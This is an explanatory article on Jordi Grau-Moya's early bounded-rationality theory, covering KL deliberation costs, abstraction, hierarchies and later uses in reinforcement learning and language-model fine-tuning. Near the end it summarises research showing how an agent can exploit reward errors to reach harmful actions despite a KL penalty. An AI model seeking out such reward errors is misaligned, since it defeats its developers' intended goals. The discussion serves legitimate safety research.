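# Jordi Grau-Moya's early work on bounded rationality and decision-making

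## The basic idea: paying for deliberation in bits

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, whose limited time or computing power keeps it from finding the best action. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied it since the 1950s. Between 2012 and 2017, Jordi Grau-Moya worked on a mathematical theory of bounded rationality that penalizes thinking and measures it in bits. Grau-Moya was then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, and has worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind since June 2020.

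Daniel Braun, who trained in physics, biology and philosophy, set up the Tübingen group in 2011 with a fellowship from the German Research Foundation, according to Ulm University's profile *Prof. Dr. Dr. Daniel Alexander Braun*. The group was called "Sensorimotor Learning and Decision-making" and belonged to the Max Planck Institutes for Biological Cybernetics and for Intelligent Systems. Pedro Ortega wrote the founding papers of the theory with Braun, and Tim Genewein and Felix Leibfried later worked on extensions of it alongside Grau-Moya. They wanted to know what an agent should do, and what people actually do, when finding the best action takes more computation than the agent can do. In several papers, they also studied how to act on a model of the world that may be wrong.

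The core of the theory comes from Ortega and Braun, not Grau-Moya. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, dates the first derivation to a conference paper, Ortega and Braun (2011), *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. A fuller account followed in Ortega and Braun (2012), *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, which the *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* published the next year, so later work cites it as Ortega and Braun (2013). Grau-Moya openly adopted their model in the doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* (2016), then extended it.

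The theory starts from a gap in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how desirable it is. For every available action, the agent weighs the utilities of the outcomes by their probabilities and adds them up, then takes the action with the highest total. This account ignores the effort of doing the calculation. The omission does no harm when the agent has few options and enough time, but an agent cannot evaluate millions of options, and even a short list may be too long for an agent in a hurry. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope that must choose which way to flee while a predator closes in. The economist Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop.

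In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) explain why bounded rationality cannot be defined as maximising utility minus the cost of thinking. Maximising this difference is itself a decision problem that requires perfect rationality. It is usually harder than the original problem, and solving it has a cost that the agent left out. Including that cost creates a third problem, and so on. Ortega and colleagues instead suppose that the agent does not reason about its limits. It searches for the best option until it unexpectedly runs out of resources, then acts on whatever it has. An observer of many such choices can describe them as a trade-off between utility and effort, although the agent never computed one.

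### The objective and its solution

The description needs a starting point, the agent's *prior policy*: the probabilities p₀(x) with which it would choose each action x by default, before any deliberation. Deliberation turns these into new probabilities p(x). The theory measures the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

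The divergence is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent commits to actions that were unlikely under the default. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Ortega and Braun derive this measure from three requirements on the cost of bringing an event about. The cost must depend only on the event's probability, reaching a result in two stages must cost the same as reaching it in one, and less probable events must cost more. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability meets all three, and averaging such costs over the agent's possible choices yields the KL term. The second requirement largely determines the logarithmic form, but it is also the easiest to doubt, since a real search may well take more or less effort when someone splits it into stages.

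The agent's objective, which the group calls the *free energy* after a similar quantity in physics, is expected utility minus the price of the deliberation:

F(p) = Σₓ p(x) U(x) − (1/α) KL(p‖p₀)

The number α is the *rationality parameter*. Each nat of deliberation costs 1/α units of utility, so a high α means that thinking is cheap. (Several of the group's papers write β for it.) The policy that maximises F has a simple form:

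p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p₀(x) exp(αU(x))

The agent multiplies each action's prior probability by the exponential of α times its utility, then divides by Z so that the results sum to one. As α falls to 0, the exponentials all approach 1 and the agent follows its prior policy. As α grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1, which makes expected utility maximisation a special case of the model. For values in between, the agent chooses at random, with probabilities shifted towards better actions. If the prior policy gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to the "softmax" rule long familiar in psychology and machine learning. Ortega and Braun regard the explicit prior as the feature that distinguishes their model from earlier ones in game theory.

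A line of algebra shows why p\* is the maximum. Solving the formula for U(x) and putting the result back into F gives, for any policy p whatever,

F(p) = (1/α) log Z − (1/α) KL(p‖p\*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive, so F is largest when p equals p\*. This maximum, (1/α) log Z, is the *free energy difference*. It is the most an agent can gain, net of costs, when it faces a new set of utilities.

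Suppose an agent considers eight options equally likely by default, with one worth 1 and the other seven worth 0. If it chooses without deliberating, it picks the option worth 1 an eighth of the time.

| α | Chance of the good option | Deliberation, in bits | Deliberation, priced in utility | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.12 | 0.085 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 1.45 | 0.335 | 0.407 |
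| 6 | 0.983 | 2.83 | 0.327 | 0.656 |

Since the good option is worth 1, the second column is also the expected utility. Each additional bit improves the odds by less. Going from α = 1 to α = 3 adds about 1.3 bits and raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points, while the next 1.4 bits raise it by only 24. Certainty would take exactly 3 bits, the information needed to single out one option among eight.

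Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, prove that such an agent's expected utility is at most log(1/p₀)/α below the maximum, where p₀ is the default probability of the best action. In the example, this bound is about 2.08/α, which is loose. At α = 6 it is 0.35, while the actual shortfall is 0.02, and at α = 1 it is too large to be informative.

### Whether a bit measures computation

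The KL divergence compares the agent's initial and final probabilities, but it does not count the steps in between, which use a computer's or brain's resources. Braun later addressed this problem with Gottwald in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (2019). They point out that the resources needed to narrow down a set of options depend on the process, since striking out candidates one after another takes longer than repeatedly halving a sorted list. Among eight options, halving finds the target in three comparisons, while checking one by one takes four and a half on average and drawing at random, with repeats allowed, takes eight. All three processes remove the same 3 bits of uncertainty, but only halving takes the same number of steps as bits, and it needs a list that is already sorted. Gottwald and Braun treat KL divergence as one of many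 admissible cost functions, and find evidence that it might describe the minimum resources any strategy needs. As a lower bound on the resources actually used, it has a weaker role than the early papers gave it.

The group had earlier answered the objection with an algorithm, *rejection sampling*. The agent draws an option from its prior policy, looks up the option's utility U, and accepts it with probability exp(α(U − T)), where T is a target at least as high as the best available utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The accepted options follow p\* exactly, and the agent never has to compute Z, which would require going through every option. In the example, with T = 1, the agent always accepts the good option when it draws it. It accepts a worthless one 37% of the time at α = 1, 5% at α = 3 and 0.25% at α = 6.

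Braun and Ortega give the average number of draws as exp(αT)/Z, which is about 2.2, 5.9 and 7.9 for the three values of α. The number of draws therefore rises with the number of bits, but the two match only roughly. Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, state that the average can never be lower than the exponential of the KL divergence, which in the example is 1.1, 2.7 and 7.1 draws. At α = 1 and α = 3, the agent needs about twice this minimum. The average also depends on how well the agent guesses T. An agent that does not know the best utility is 1 and uses T = 2 needs about 119 draws at α = 3 instead of 5.9.

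The search effort in rejection sampling does not depend on the number of options, as long as the mix of good and bad ones stays the same. If an eighth of a million options were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the agent would still need 5.9 draws at α = 3, while an exhaustive search would need a million evaluations. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent facing a million policies and found that the search effort grew roughly in proportion to α.

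This shows that one algorithm's workload rises with the KL cost, but not that the same holds for algorithms in general. Grau-Moya writes in the thesis that the link between information and algorithmic resources "is not clear and has to be studied case by case". In 2012, Ortega and Braun left the relation to running time and memory for future work, and Grau-Moya and colleagues still listed it as open five years later.

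### Acting before the thinking is done

Everything so far assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent deliberates. Grau-Moya's own contribution to the basic theory was to drop that assumption. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, presented at a workshop at Lake Tahoe in December 2013, Grau-Moya and Braun (2013) considered an agent that is always one step late. When the utilities change, the agent acts once more on its old policy before working out the new one. They call the resulting loss *dissipated utility*, which is the free energy difference minus what the agent actually gained.

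The term comes from thermodynamics. A gas that pushes out a piston very slowly can do work equal to the free energy difference, whereas a fast expansion wastes part of it as heat. The agent's loss has the same mathematical form, (1/α) KL(p₀‖p\*), where KL is the divergence of the stale policy from the one the agent should have used. Suppose the eight options are all worthless, then change to the values in the example, and the agent has to act at once on its uniform prior. It earns 0.125 on average. At α = 3 it could have netted 0.407, so it dissipates 0.282, and at α = 6 it dissipates 0.531. The more capable agent wastes more on the first step because it had more to gain.

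An agent wastes less when utilities change more slowly. Grau-Moya and Braun simulated an agent with two actions whose utilities shift by −2 and +5, either in one jump or in several equal steps, with the agent adapting after each. At α = 5 the free energy difference is about 4.86. A single jump wastes 3.36 of it, while four steps waste 0.74, nearly all in the first step. The loss approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The four-step example is an easy case because the same action stays best throughout. Grau-Moya and Braun note that where the best action keeps changing, even an agent with a high α can keep losing heavily.

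The sixth chapter of Grau-Moya's thesis extends the problem to agents with limited time to think before they act, like a chess player with a clock running. A version written with the physicist Matthias Krüger and Braun appeared in the journal *Entropy* in December 2017. Such an agent's deliberation counts against its net gain even if it runs out of time to finish. If it ends up with a policy p, its net gain is F(p), which by the identity given earlier is (1/α) KL(p‖p\*) less than the free energy difference. A KL divergence is never negative, so the net gain cannot exceed the free energy difference. Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun call this a second law for decision-making. Suppose the agent in the eight-option example uses rejection sampling at α = 3, with a deadline of three draws, and falls back on its prior policy if it accepts none of them. It then picks the good option 39% of the time instead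 of 74%, and its net gain is 0.31 out of a possible 0.41.

Besides the inequality, which only bounds the loss, the same paper derives an exact equation, a counterpart of one that the physicist Christopher Jarzynski found for systems driven out of equilibrium. Suppose an agent faces the same changing problem many times, and we multiply its net gain from each run by α and take the exponential. The average of these numbers equals the exponential of α times the free energy difference, however rushed the runs were. We can therefore use a hurried agent's gains to calculate what it could have netted with unlimited time. The eight-option agent that acts on its prior policy satisfies the equation at α = 3. An eighth of its runs contribute exp(3), about 20.1, and the rest contribute 1, so the average is 3.39. A third of the logarithm of 3.39 is 0.407, which matches the free energy difference in the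 table. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove one version of the equation for agents that act before adapting and another for agents that deliberate first, with the cost of deliberation included in the net gain.

Applying the equality to real data would take care because rare lucky runs dominate the average. In the example at α = 6, one run in eight contributes 98% of the average, so an estimate from a short record could be badly wrong. The proofs also assume that α stays constant, that the agent starts out fully adapted, and that its actions do not influence how the utilities change. The last assumption excludes many situations in which an agent's choices alter its later options. Grau-Moya and colleagues checked the relations in simulations. They also proposed recording people's choices under time pressure and again with as much time as they want, then computing the dissipated utility from the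 difference between the two sets.

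## Abstraction and hierarchy as results of limited capacity

An agent that meets many situations could deliberate afresh in each one, but every departure from its default takes computation. In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) asked how such an agent should behave when its capacity is limited. They hypothesized that agents treat different situations alike because they lack the capacity to tell them apart. On this account, forming abstractions saves computation, contrary to the usual assumption that it requires more.

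Tim Genewein, the paper's first author, conceived the project with Braun. Grau-Moya ran simulations with Genewein and helped write the paper. Its central idea is that an agent processes information more efficiently if it ignores what is irrelevant. Genewein and Braun had already argued this in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013).

### Choosing the best default

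The basic theory takes the prior policy as given. Suppose instead that the agent can choose its prior policy p₀, but has to use the same one everywhere. It meets situation w with probability p(w) and then takes action a with probability p(a|w). Its average deliberation cost splits into two parts:

Σ_w p(w) KL(p(a|w)‖p₀(a)) = I(W;A) + KL(p(a)‖p₀(a))

Here p(a) = Σ_w p(w) p(a|w) is the overall frequency with which the agent takes each action. Only the last term depends on the prior policy, and it vanishes when p₀ equals p(a). The best prior policy is therefore the agent's own average behaviour. The remaining term, I(W;A), is the *mutual information* between situation and action, which measures how much an observer can learn about the situation from the action alone. It is zero if the agent acts the same way in every situation and high if each situation has its own action.

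The agent now maximises its expected utility minus (1/α) I(W;A). Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, has the same form. When a channel has too little capacity to carry a signal in full, the theory finds the encoding with the least distortion. For a decision-maker, the channel runs from situations to actions, and the distortion is lost utility. Economists call this framework "rational inattention".

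The solution is a pair of equations:

p\*(a|w) = p(a) exp(αU(w,a)) / Z(w)

p(a) = Σ_w p(w) p\*(a|w)

The first equation is the formula from the basic theory, with the average behaviour as the prior policy. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so one starts with a guess for p(a), computes the responses, averages them into a new p(a) and repeats. This procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from 1972, provably reaches the best solution if the first guess gives some probability to every action that the solution uses.

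### The recommender example

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the result with a shop that sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. The 13 possible purchases fall into four categories (computers, small appliances, fruit and baking), which form two super-categories, electronics and food. Recommending the right specific item is worth 3, the best-seller of the right category 2.2, and the best-seller of the right super-category 1.6.

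A simplified version shows why the best level of detail depends on α. In this version, all purchases are equally likely, each belongs to one category and has its own best match, and the shop always makes the same recommendation after a given purchase. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the recommendations, a measure of how varied they are.

| Rule | Utility | Cost in nats | Net, α = 0.8 | Net, α = 1 | Net, α = 1.3 | Net, α = 2 |
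|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the food best-seller | 0.86 | 0 | **0.86** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Super-category best-seller | 1.6 | 0.69 | 0.74 | **0.91** | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Category best-seller | 2.2 | 1.38 | 0.48 | 0.82 | **1.14** | 1.51 |
| Specific item | 3 | 2.56 | −0.21 | 0.44 | 1.03 | **1.72** |

As the penalty for using information falls, each rule in turn becomes the best. At α = 1.3, the shop should recommend by category, although recommending specific items would earn more per sale.

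Genewein and colleagues' solution for α = 1.3 mostly agrees. The shop recommends a category best-seller for every product except the last three on the list, which are baking soda, baker's yeast and muffin cups. The exceptions come from two irregularities that the table leaves out. Flour is a perfect match for both yeast and muffin cups, and pancake mix goes as well with the fruit best-seller as with the baking one. If the shop treats pancake mix as fruit and recommends flour for yeast and muffin cups and vinegar for baking soda, it nets 1.21 by the same arithmetic, compared with 1.14 for the plain category rule.

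When the researchers raised α gradually, the solution stayed almost the same over a range of values and then changed abruptly. Genewein and colleagues attribute these jumps to the sharp structure of the utilities. In a category of three products, for example, the shop can put prior probability on the best-seller or spread it over the three specific items. For each unit of prior probability, the best-seller adds exp(2.2α) to each product's Z, while the specific items add (exp(3α) + 2)/3. Whichever option adds more should get all the prior probability. The two are equal at α ≈ 1.33, where the shop switches from the category-level best-seller to the specific items. With fixed rules, the switch would come later, at about 1.48, because they exclude partly random policies that need less information processing.

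Genewein and colleagues report that the net value sometimes fell as α rose. But a higher α lowers the penalty on every policy, so the best attainable net value can never fall. The dips in their published curves must come from how they computed or plotted the net value.

### Learning the default from experience

The algorithm has to compute the sum Z(w) for every situation, which a bounded agent cannot afford. At a workshop in Montreal, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, proposed a learning rule that avoids this sum. They write the prior policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ. At each step, the agent meets a random situation and chooses an action a by rejection sampling from its current prior policy. It then updates the parameters:

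θ ← θ + (η/α) ∇ log p_θ(a)

η sets the step size. Each update slightly raises the default probability of the action the agent just took. Averaged over many steps, the updates move the parameters in the direction that increases the free energy fastest.

Grau-Moya and Braun tested the rule on a problem with ten actions, five situations and random utilities, which was small enough to solve exactly for comparison. The learned prior policy converged to the exact one, more slowly for higher α. As the prior improved, the agent needed fewer draws per decision. With a high α, the prior ended up spread over all the actions that were best in at least one situation, whereas with a low α it was concentrated on the few that did well on average.

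The rule combines slow learning of habits with fast deliberation in the moment, and Grau-Moya and Braun suggested that human decisions may work similarly. They offered no human data and called the simulations a proof of concept. The rule should work for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, but they did not test this. The agent still needs a good target value for its rejection sampling.

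### Perception shaped by action

So far the agent sees its situation perfectly. Genewein and colleagues next consider an agent with limited perception, which forms a percept x of situation w and then chooses an action from the percept alone. Each stage has its own price, so the agent maximises

E[U] − (1/α₁) I(W;X) − (1/α₂) I(X;A)

The best percepts follow the usual formula, except that the utility is replaced by the free energy of the decision that follows each percept. A good percept therefore only has to carry the distinctions the agent will act on, and need not be an accurate picture of the world.

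In their simulation, an animal meets others of nine sizes: three of small prey, three of medium-sized prey and three of large predators. The animal can ambush, sneak up or flee. It also knows a special way of sneaking up on each size of small prey, which works better than the general one if it has judged the size correctly. Special ambushes for medium-sized prey bring no advantage. For comparison, the researchers simulated a second animal that perceives sizes with random error.

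When processing was only lightly penalised at both stages, both animals' percepts carried about 2 bits of information. The animal with the noisy sensor confused neighbouring sizes throughout the range. The optimised animal told the three small sizes apart and grouped the rest into "medium" and "large". It still earned the highest utility possible in the task. If all sizes are equally likely, distinguishing these five classes takes 2.11 bits, compared with 3.17 for all nine sizes.

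The researchers then made the penalty on processing information for action ten times larger by lowering α₂ from 10 to 1. Under this penalty, the optimised animal no longer used different hunting methods for small and medium-sized prey, and its percepts were reduced to "predator" and "prey". It gained about 3 units of utility, no more than the animal with the noisy sensor, but used less perceptual information. When the researchers instead increased the penalty on perceptual information by lowering α₁ from 8 to 1, the percepts were again reduced to predator and prey. The optimised animal then gained more utility than the animal with the noisy sensor while using the same amount of perceptual information.

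The comparison favours the optimised animal by design, because the researchers fitted its percepts to the same utilities they used to score it, while the noisy sensor treated every size alike. Still, the simulation illustrates the testable prediction that an animal's categories should depend on what it can do as well as what it can sense.

### Dividing the work

In a chain from perception to action, the action can never reflect more information about the situation than the narrower stage carries, so adding stages in series does not help when capacity is small. Genewein and colleagues show that stages arranged in parallel can make up for a small capacity. One stage uses the situation W to select a model X, which is a prior policy suited to a group of situations. A further stage uses the situation again to move from that prior policy to an action A. The penalty is (1/α₁) I(W;X) for selecting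 the model and (1/α₃) I(W;A|X) for then choosing the action.

Their example is a clinic in which an automated system sends each patient to one of three specialists. Patients have a heart disease or one of two lung diseases, and each disease comes in two types. Treatments for the exact type work best, but there are also general treatments for each disease, and a weaker one that works for either lung disease.

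When capacity is tight and all six types are equally common, the best system assigns one specialist to each disease. The heart specialist does further tests to find the type, because the general heart treatment is worse than the general lung treatments. The lung specialists do no further tests. When heart disease becomes more common, each type of heart disease gets its own specialist, and the third specialist sees all lung patients, with just enough capacity (1 bit) to tell the two lung diseases apart. The categories thus depend on how often each disease occurs as well as on the treatments.

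With more processing capacity, the clinic can give every patient the exact treatment, which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Suppose that no processing unit can handle more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A single unit then cannot choose the treatment alone, but one unit can pick among three specialists (1.58 bits) and another can decide between the two remaining types (1 bit).

Dividing the decision into two stages doesn't reduce the information needed, because the bits used at the two stages always add up to at least the information that the final action carries about the situation. If every unit lost the same utility per bit, a two-stage system could at best match a single unit. The two-stage clinic does better because Genewein and colleagues assumed that small units lose one unit of utility for every 15 bits they process, instead of every 10. Processing the same 2.6 bits then reduces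 utility by 0.17 instead of 0.26.

The two-stage system benefits from sharing the work only under two conditions. First, the penalty per bit must be lower for selecting a model than for the specialists' work, or the system would leave everything to the specialists. Second, there must be too few models for selection alone to determine the treatment. With six models instead of three, the automated system would pick the exact treatment by itself. The researchers barely met the first condition, setting α₁ to 15 and α₃ to 14.999. They leave open whether hierarchies have other advantages, for instance that the upper levels might need little change when the environment changes.

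In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), Gottwald and Braun later extended the theory to any number of steps and agents. They gave each agent a fixed capacity limit instead of assuming that small units need fewer resources, and compared systems with up to three steps and ten agents on twelve kinds of task. The six designs that performed best on average were all hierarchies, with coordinators above and specialists below. In most of their tests, nearly all agents had equal capacity, which they acknowledge favours designs that spread choices evenly.

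The solutions for the animal and the clinic may not be optimal. Genewein and colleagues had no proof that alternating updates find the optimum with more than one stage, and different starting points sometimes led to different solutions. They describe the simulations as toy examples. Gottwald and Braun state that the updates converge, but possibly only to a local optimum. In their simulations, the starting point made little difference on average.

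### A test with people

*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019) tested whether people give coarser answers when they can process less. Grau-Moya was not involved. Eleven people, including the lead author, watched half-second clips in which some of the moving dots traced one of twelve ellipses, ranging from almost a vertical line to almost a circle. They then reported the ellipse's roundness on a panel with three rows of buttons. A correct answer earned 1 point on the top row, which divided the scale into twelve intervals, 0.8 on the middle row, which had six, and 0.6 on the bottom row, which had three. Wrong answers earned nothing.

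The researchers varied how well the noise hid the ellipse (three levels) and how long people had to answer (5 seconds or 450 milliseconds). Each person did 600 trials in each of the six conditions. A simple computer program identified every ellipse correctly at all noise levels, so the clips contained enough information, and people's own processing limited their performance.

As the theory predicts, people chose coarser answers in the harder conditions. They went through the conditions from easy to hard, so practice would have worked against this result. To see how well people chose, the researchers measured the mutual information between ellipses and answers, then computed the highest score possible with that much information. Someone with no information could average 0.2 points by always pressing the same large button. People achieved about 70% of the possible gain over this baseline.

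They did better on the margin, gaining 0.22 points for each extra bit between conditions, compared with a theoretical optimum of 0.21. The optimum is close to 0.2 because each finer row takes one more bit and is worth 0.2 points more.

Part of the shortfall arises because the basic model treats all wrong answers alike, whereas people's errors clustered around the correct answer and they identified extreme shapes more precisely than those in the middle. Lindig-León and colleagues compared several explanations by how well they predicted answers not used to fit them. Explanations based on fixed priors predicted poorly, and distorted payoff values could not explain the better performance on extreme shapes. Models with noisy perception predicted the answers best, although a model with separate steps for choosing the row and the button predicted the row better. The experiment could not show people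 forming their own abstractions because the panel supplied the three levels in advance.

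## What carried over into later work on AI safety

Before joining DeepMind, Grau-Moya worked on reinforcement learning at PROWLER.io, a company in Cambridge, England. At both companies he kept using the KL penalty and the idea that an agent can learn its default policy. At DeepMind he also wrote papers on risk, which take up another topic of the doctoral thesis, agents that distrust their own models. Citations document most of these links to his early work. The others rest on a shared formula or topic, which is weaker evidence because several research groups were using KL penalties.

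### A learned default for game-playing agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate these long-run rewards, because most tasks have too many situations to list. In *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Bou-Ammar (2017) applied the information penalty to such a network and varied the penalty's weight during training. The title repeats the subtitle of the 2015 paper on abstraction and hierarchy, and they cite both that paper and Ortega and Braun.

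Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, let the default policy change as well. Soft Q-learning, the method they started from, has a fixed default that gives every action the same probability, so its penalty pushes the agent to keep all its options in play. This helps the agent explore, but it wastes trials if some actions are rarely useful. Their agent instead updates its default after every step:

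p₀(a) ← (1 − η) p₀(a) + η p(a|s)

Here, s is the current situation, p(a|s) is the agent's policy in it, and η is a small step size. The default therefore follows the agent's average behaviour, and the penalty becomes a penalty on mutual information, as in the 2015 paper. The agent also draws its exploratory moves from this default. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for the form of the optimal policy, and also cite an algorithm for planning several steps ahead that Grau-Moya published in 2016 with Leibfried, Genewein and Braun. This planner combined the penalty with an allowance for errors in the agent's model.

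They tested the method on 19 Atari video games, a standard benchmark at the time, and scaled the scores so that random play scored 0 and a human player 100. After 50 million steps per game, the median score was about 30% higher than with soft Q-learning and 50% higher than with DQN, a widely used method without a penalty. The new agent did best on 11 games and clearly worse on others, such as *Alien*, where it scored 40 and DQN 102. Giving soft Q-learning the new way of exploring on eight of the games helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from the changed penalty. They warn that the agent may never try an action that is useful once but harmful the rest of the time, because the default makes it too rare.

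The penalty represented a lasting limit on what an agent can process in the 2015 paper, but it is temporary in the 2019 algorithm. There, α rises as the network's prediction error falls, so a well-trained agent ends up close to ordinary Q-learning. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* that the method uses mutual information to improve exploration, not to simplify the final policy. They built an agent that keeps its penalty, which makes it closer than Grau-Moya's to the original idea of bounded rationality, and they report that it coped better with altered versions of its training environments.

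Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, extended the learned default to continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. They compared their agent with soft actor-critic, a leading method with a uniform default, on simulated robots. The learned default was consistently better on the simpler robots but only sometimes better on the more complex ones, most clearly on a four-legged robot called Ant. They note that it may not always help, since it favours actions close to past ones. They also prove that alternating updates of policy and default converge, as in the 2015 paper, if the agent's value estimates and the frequency of each situation stay fixed. They had no proof for real learning, during which both change.

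### The penalty as an imagined opponent

These papers used the penalty to raise scores. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022), which Grau-Moya and Ortega co-authored, studies a different benefit, protection against errors in the reward. A reward function is somebody's attempt to write down what an agent should achieve, and it may be wrong. The paper shows that an agent with a KL penalty behaves as if an opponent were about to alter its rewards.

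Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward r(a) of action a. A negative Δ(a) raises it. For any policy p,

(1/α) KL(p‖p₀) = max over Δ of { Σₐ p(a) Δ(a) − (1/α) [Σₐ p₀(a) exp(αΔ(a)) − 1] }

The first sum is what the agent loses through the alteration, and the rest is what the opponent pays for making it. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each Δ(a) is zero, which gives p(a) = p₀(a) exp(αΔ(a)), or

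Δ(a) = (1/α) log [p(a) / p₀(a)]

With these values, the square bracket is zero because p sums to one, and the first sum equals the KL penalty. Expected reward minus the penalty therefore equals expected reward under the opponent's worst-case changes. The opponent lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than it would by default, and raises the reward of the others.

Brekelmans and colleagues then turn the opponent's cost into a limit. The opponent may make any alteration that satisfies

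Σₐ p₀(a) exp(αΔ(a)) ≤ 1

For such an alteration, the term in square brackets is zero or negative, so the agent's loss cannot exceed the KL penalty. The policy is therefore guaranteed to earn at least its free energy under the original rewards, whatever permitted alteration the opponent makes. In tasks with many steps, the limit applies separately in each situation, and the guarantee covers the total discounted reward.

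One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. If the default gives both actions the same probability, the formulas yield the following values for the best policy.

| α | Chance of the better action | Worst change to the 1.1 | Worst change to the 0.8 | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.953 | −0.064 | +0.236 | 1.036 |

After the opponent's worst move, both actions give the same reward, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. The penalty is stronger at α = 1 than at α = 10, and the policy withstands a larger cut to the better action's reward. But if the original rewards are correct, the agent averages 0.972 at α = 1, compared with 1.086 at α = 10 and 1.1 without a penalty.

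The guarantee covers only the permitted changes to the rewards, which are quite restricted. The opponent can lower one reward only by raising another, so an error that only overrates one action is never in the set. Even with an unlimited increase elsewhere, the opponent cannot cut an action's reward by more than (1/α) log(1/p₀(a)), which is 0.069 in this example at α = 10. If the action rated 1.1 is really worth 0.5, the agent still picks it 95% of the time and earns 0.514 on average, about half the guaranteed amount, although the other action would have earned 0.8. Small errors outside the set can be harmless, but nothing ensures this. The guarantee also applies only to changes in rewards and assumes that actions still have the same effects.

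Brekelmans and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world, where the reward was 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping into water. When the agent was next to the goal, the worst-case opponent lowered the reward for the correct move and raised the rewards for moves towards the water. With a weak penalty, the agent followed an almost fixed route and could withstand only small reward changes.

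Many algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour (entropy) instead of a penalty for departures from a uniform default (KL divergence). Both lead to the same policy, but the bonus adds a constant to the agent's score. In the two-action example at α = 10, the guaranteed reward would become 1.105, more than the reward for either action, and the original rewards would no longer belong to the permitted set. Brekelmans and colleagues prefer the KL version because it avoids such results. The choice affects only how the policy's robustness is described.

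Brekelmans and colleagues cite the early theory directly. They cite Ortega and Braun for the penalty, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee, who had described the game for single decisions in 2014. They also cite the 2019 soft Q-learning paper, but not the 2015 paper on abstraction or the 2016 planner. The result thus draws more on the theory Grau-Moya adopted than on Grau-Moya's additions to it as a student.

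### The same penalty in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models to score well on a reward, such as one learned from people's preferences, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The best policy has the same form as in the basic theory, with the reference model as the prior policy. Brekelmans and colleagues name learning from human preferences as a case where their result matters, because the learned reward is uncertain.

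The shared formula does not show that the practice came from the Tübingen work. Kappen and Todorov were using related methods in control theory before Ortega and Braun's first paper on the subject, and reinforcement learning researchers adopted such penalties from several lines of research.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty keeps a language model safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that it becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the reference model has learned by predicting what a trusted person does. Because such a model is uncertain about what the person would do, particularly in new situations, it gives some probability to actions the person would reject. An agent can then earn a high reward through those actions while incurring a modest KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove versions of this claim for idealised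 predictors. They also fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the problem could matter in practice, but acknowledged that the systems of the time were too weak to show it in full.

The effect of an error in the reward depends heavily on the error's size. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times, and the reward wrongly rates this answer 1 and all others 0. At α = 1, the fine-tuned model gives the harmful answer 0.3% of the time. At α = 10, it does so 96% of the time. The guarantee of Brekelmans and colleagues does not help here, because correcting the error lowers one reward and raises none. A stronger penalty would help, but it would also limit improvements that the reward rates correctly.

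The robustness result and the objection are compatible because the penalty protects against limited errors that partly balance out, while Cohen and colleagues worry about large errors that an able agent seeks out. The value of staying close to the reference also depends on how good the reference is. Some developers have since dropped the penalty for certain kinds of training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason at length without it, on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. They rewarded correct answers to problems with known solutions, and such rewards are less likely to be mistaken than those from a model of human preferences.

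### Learning to be cautious

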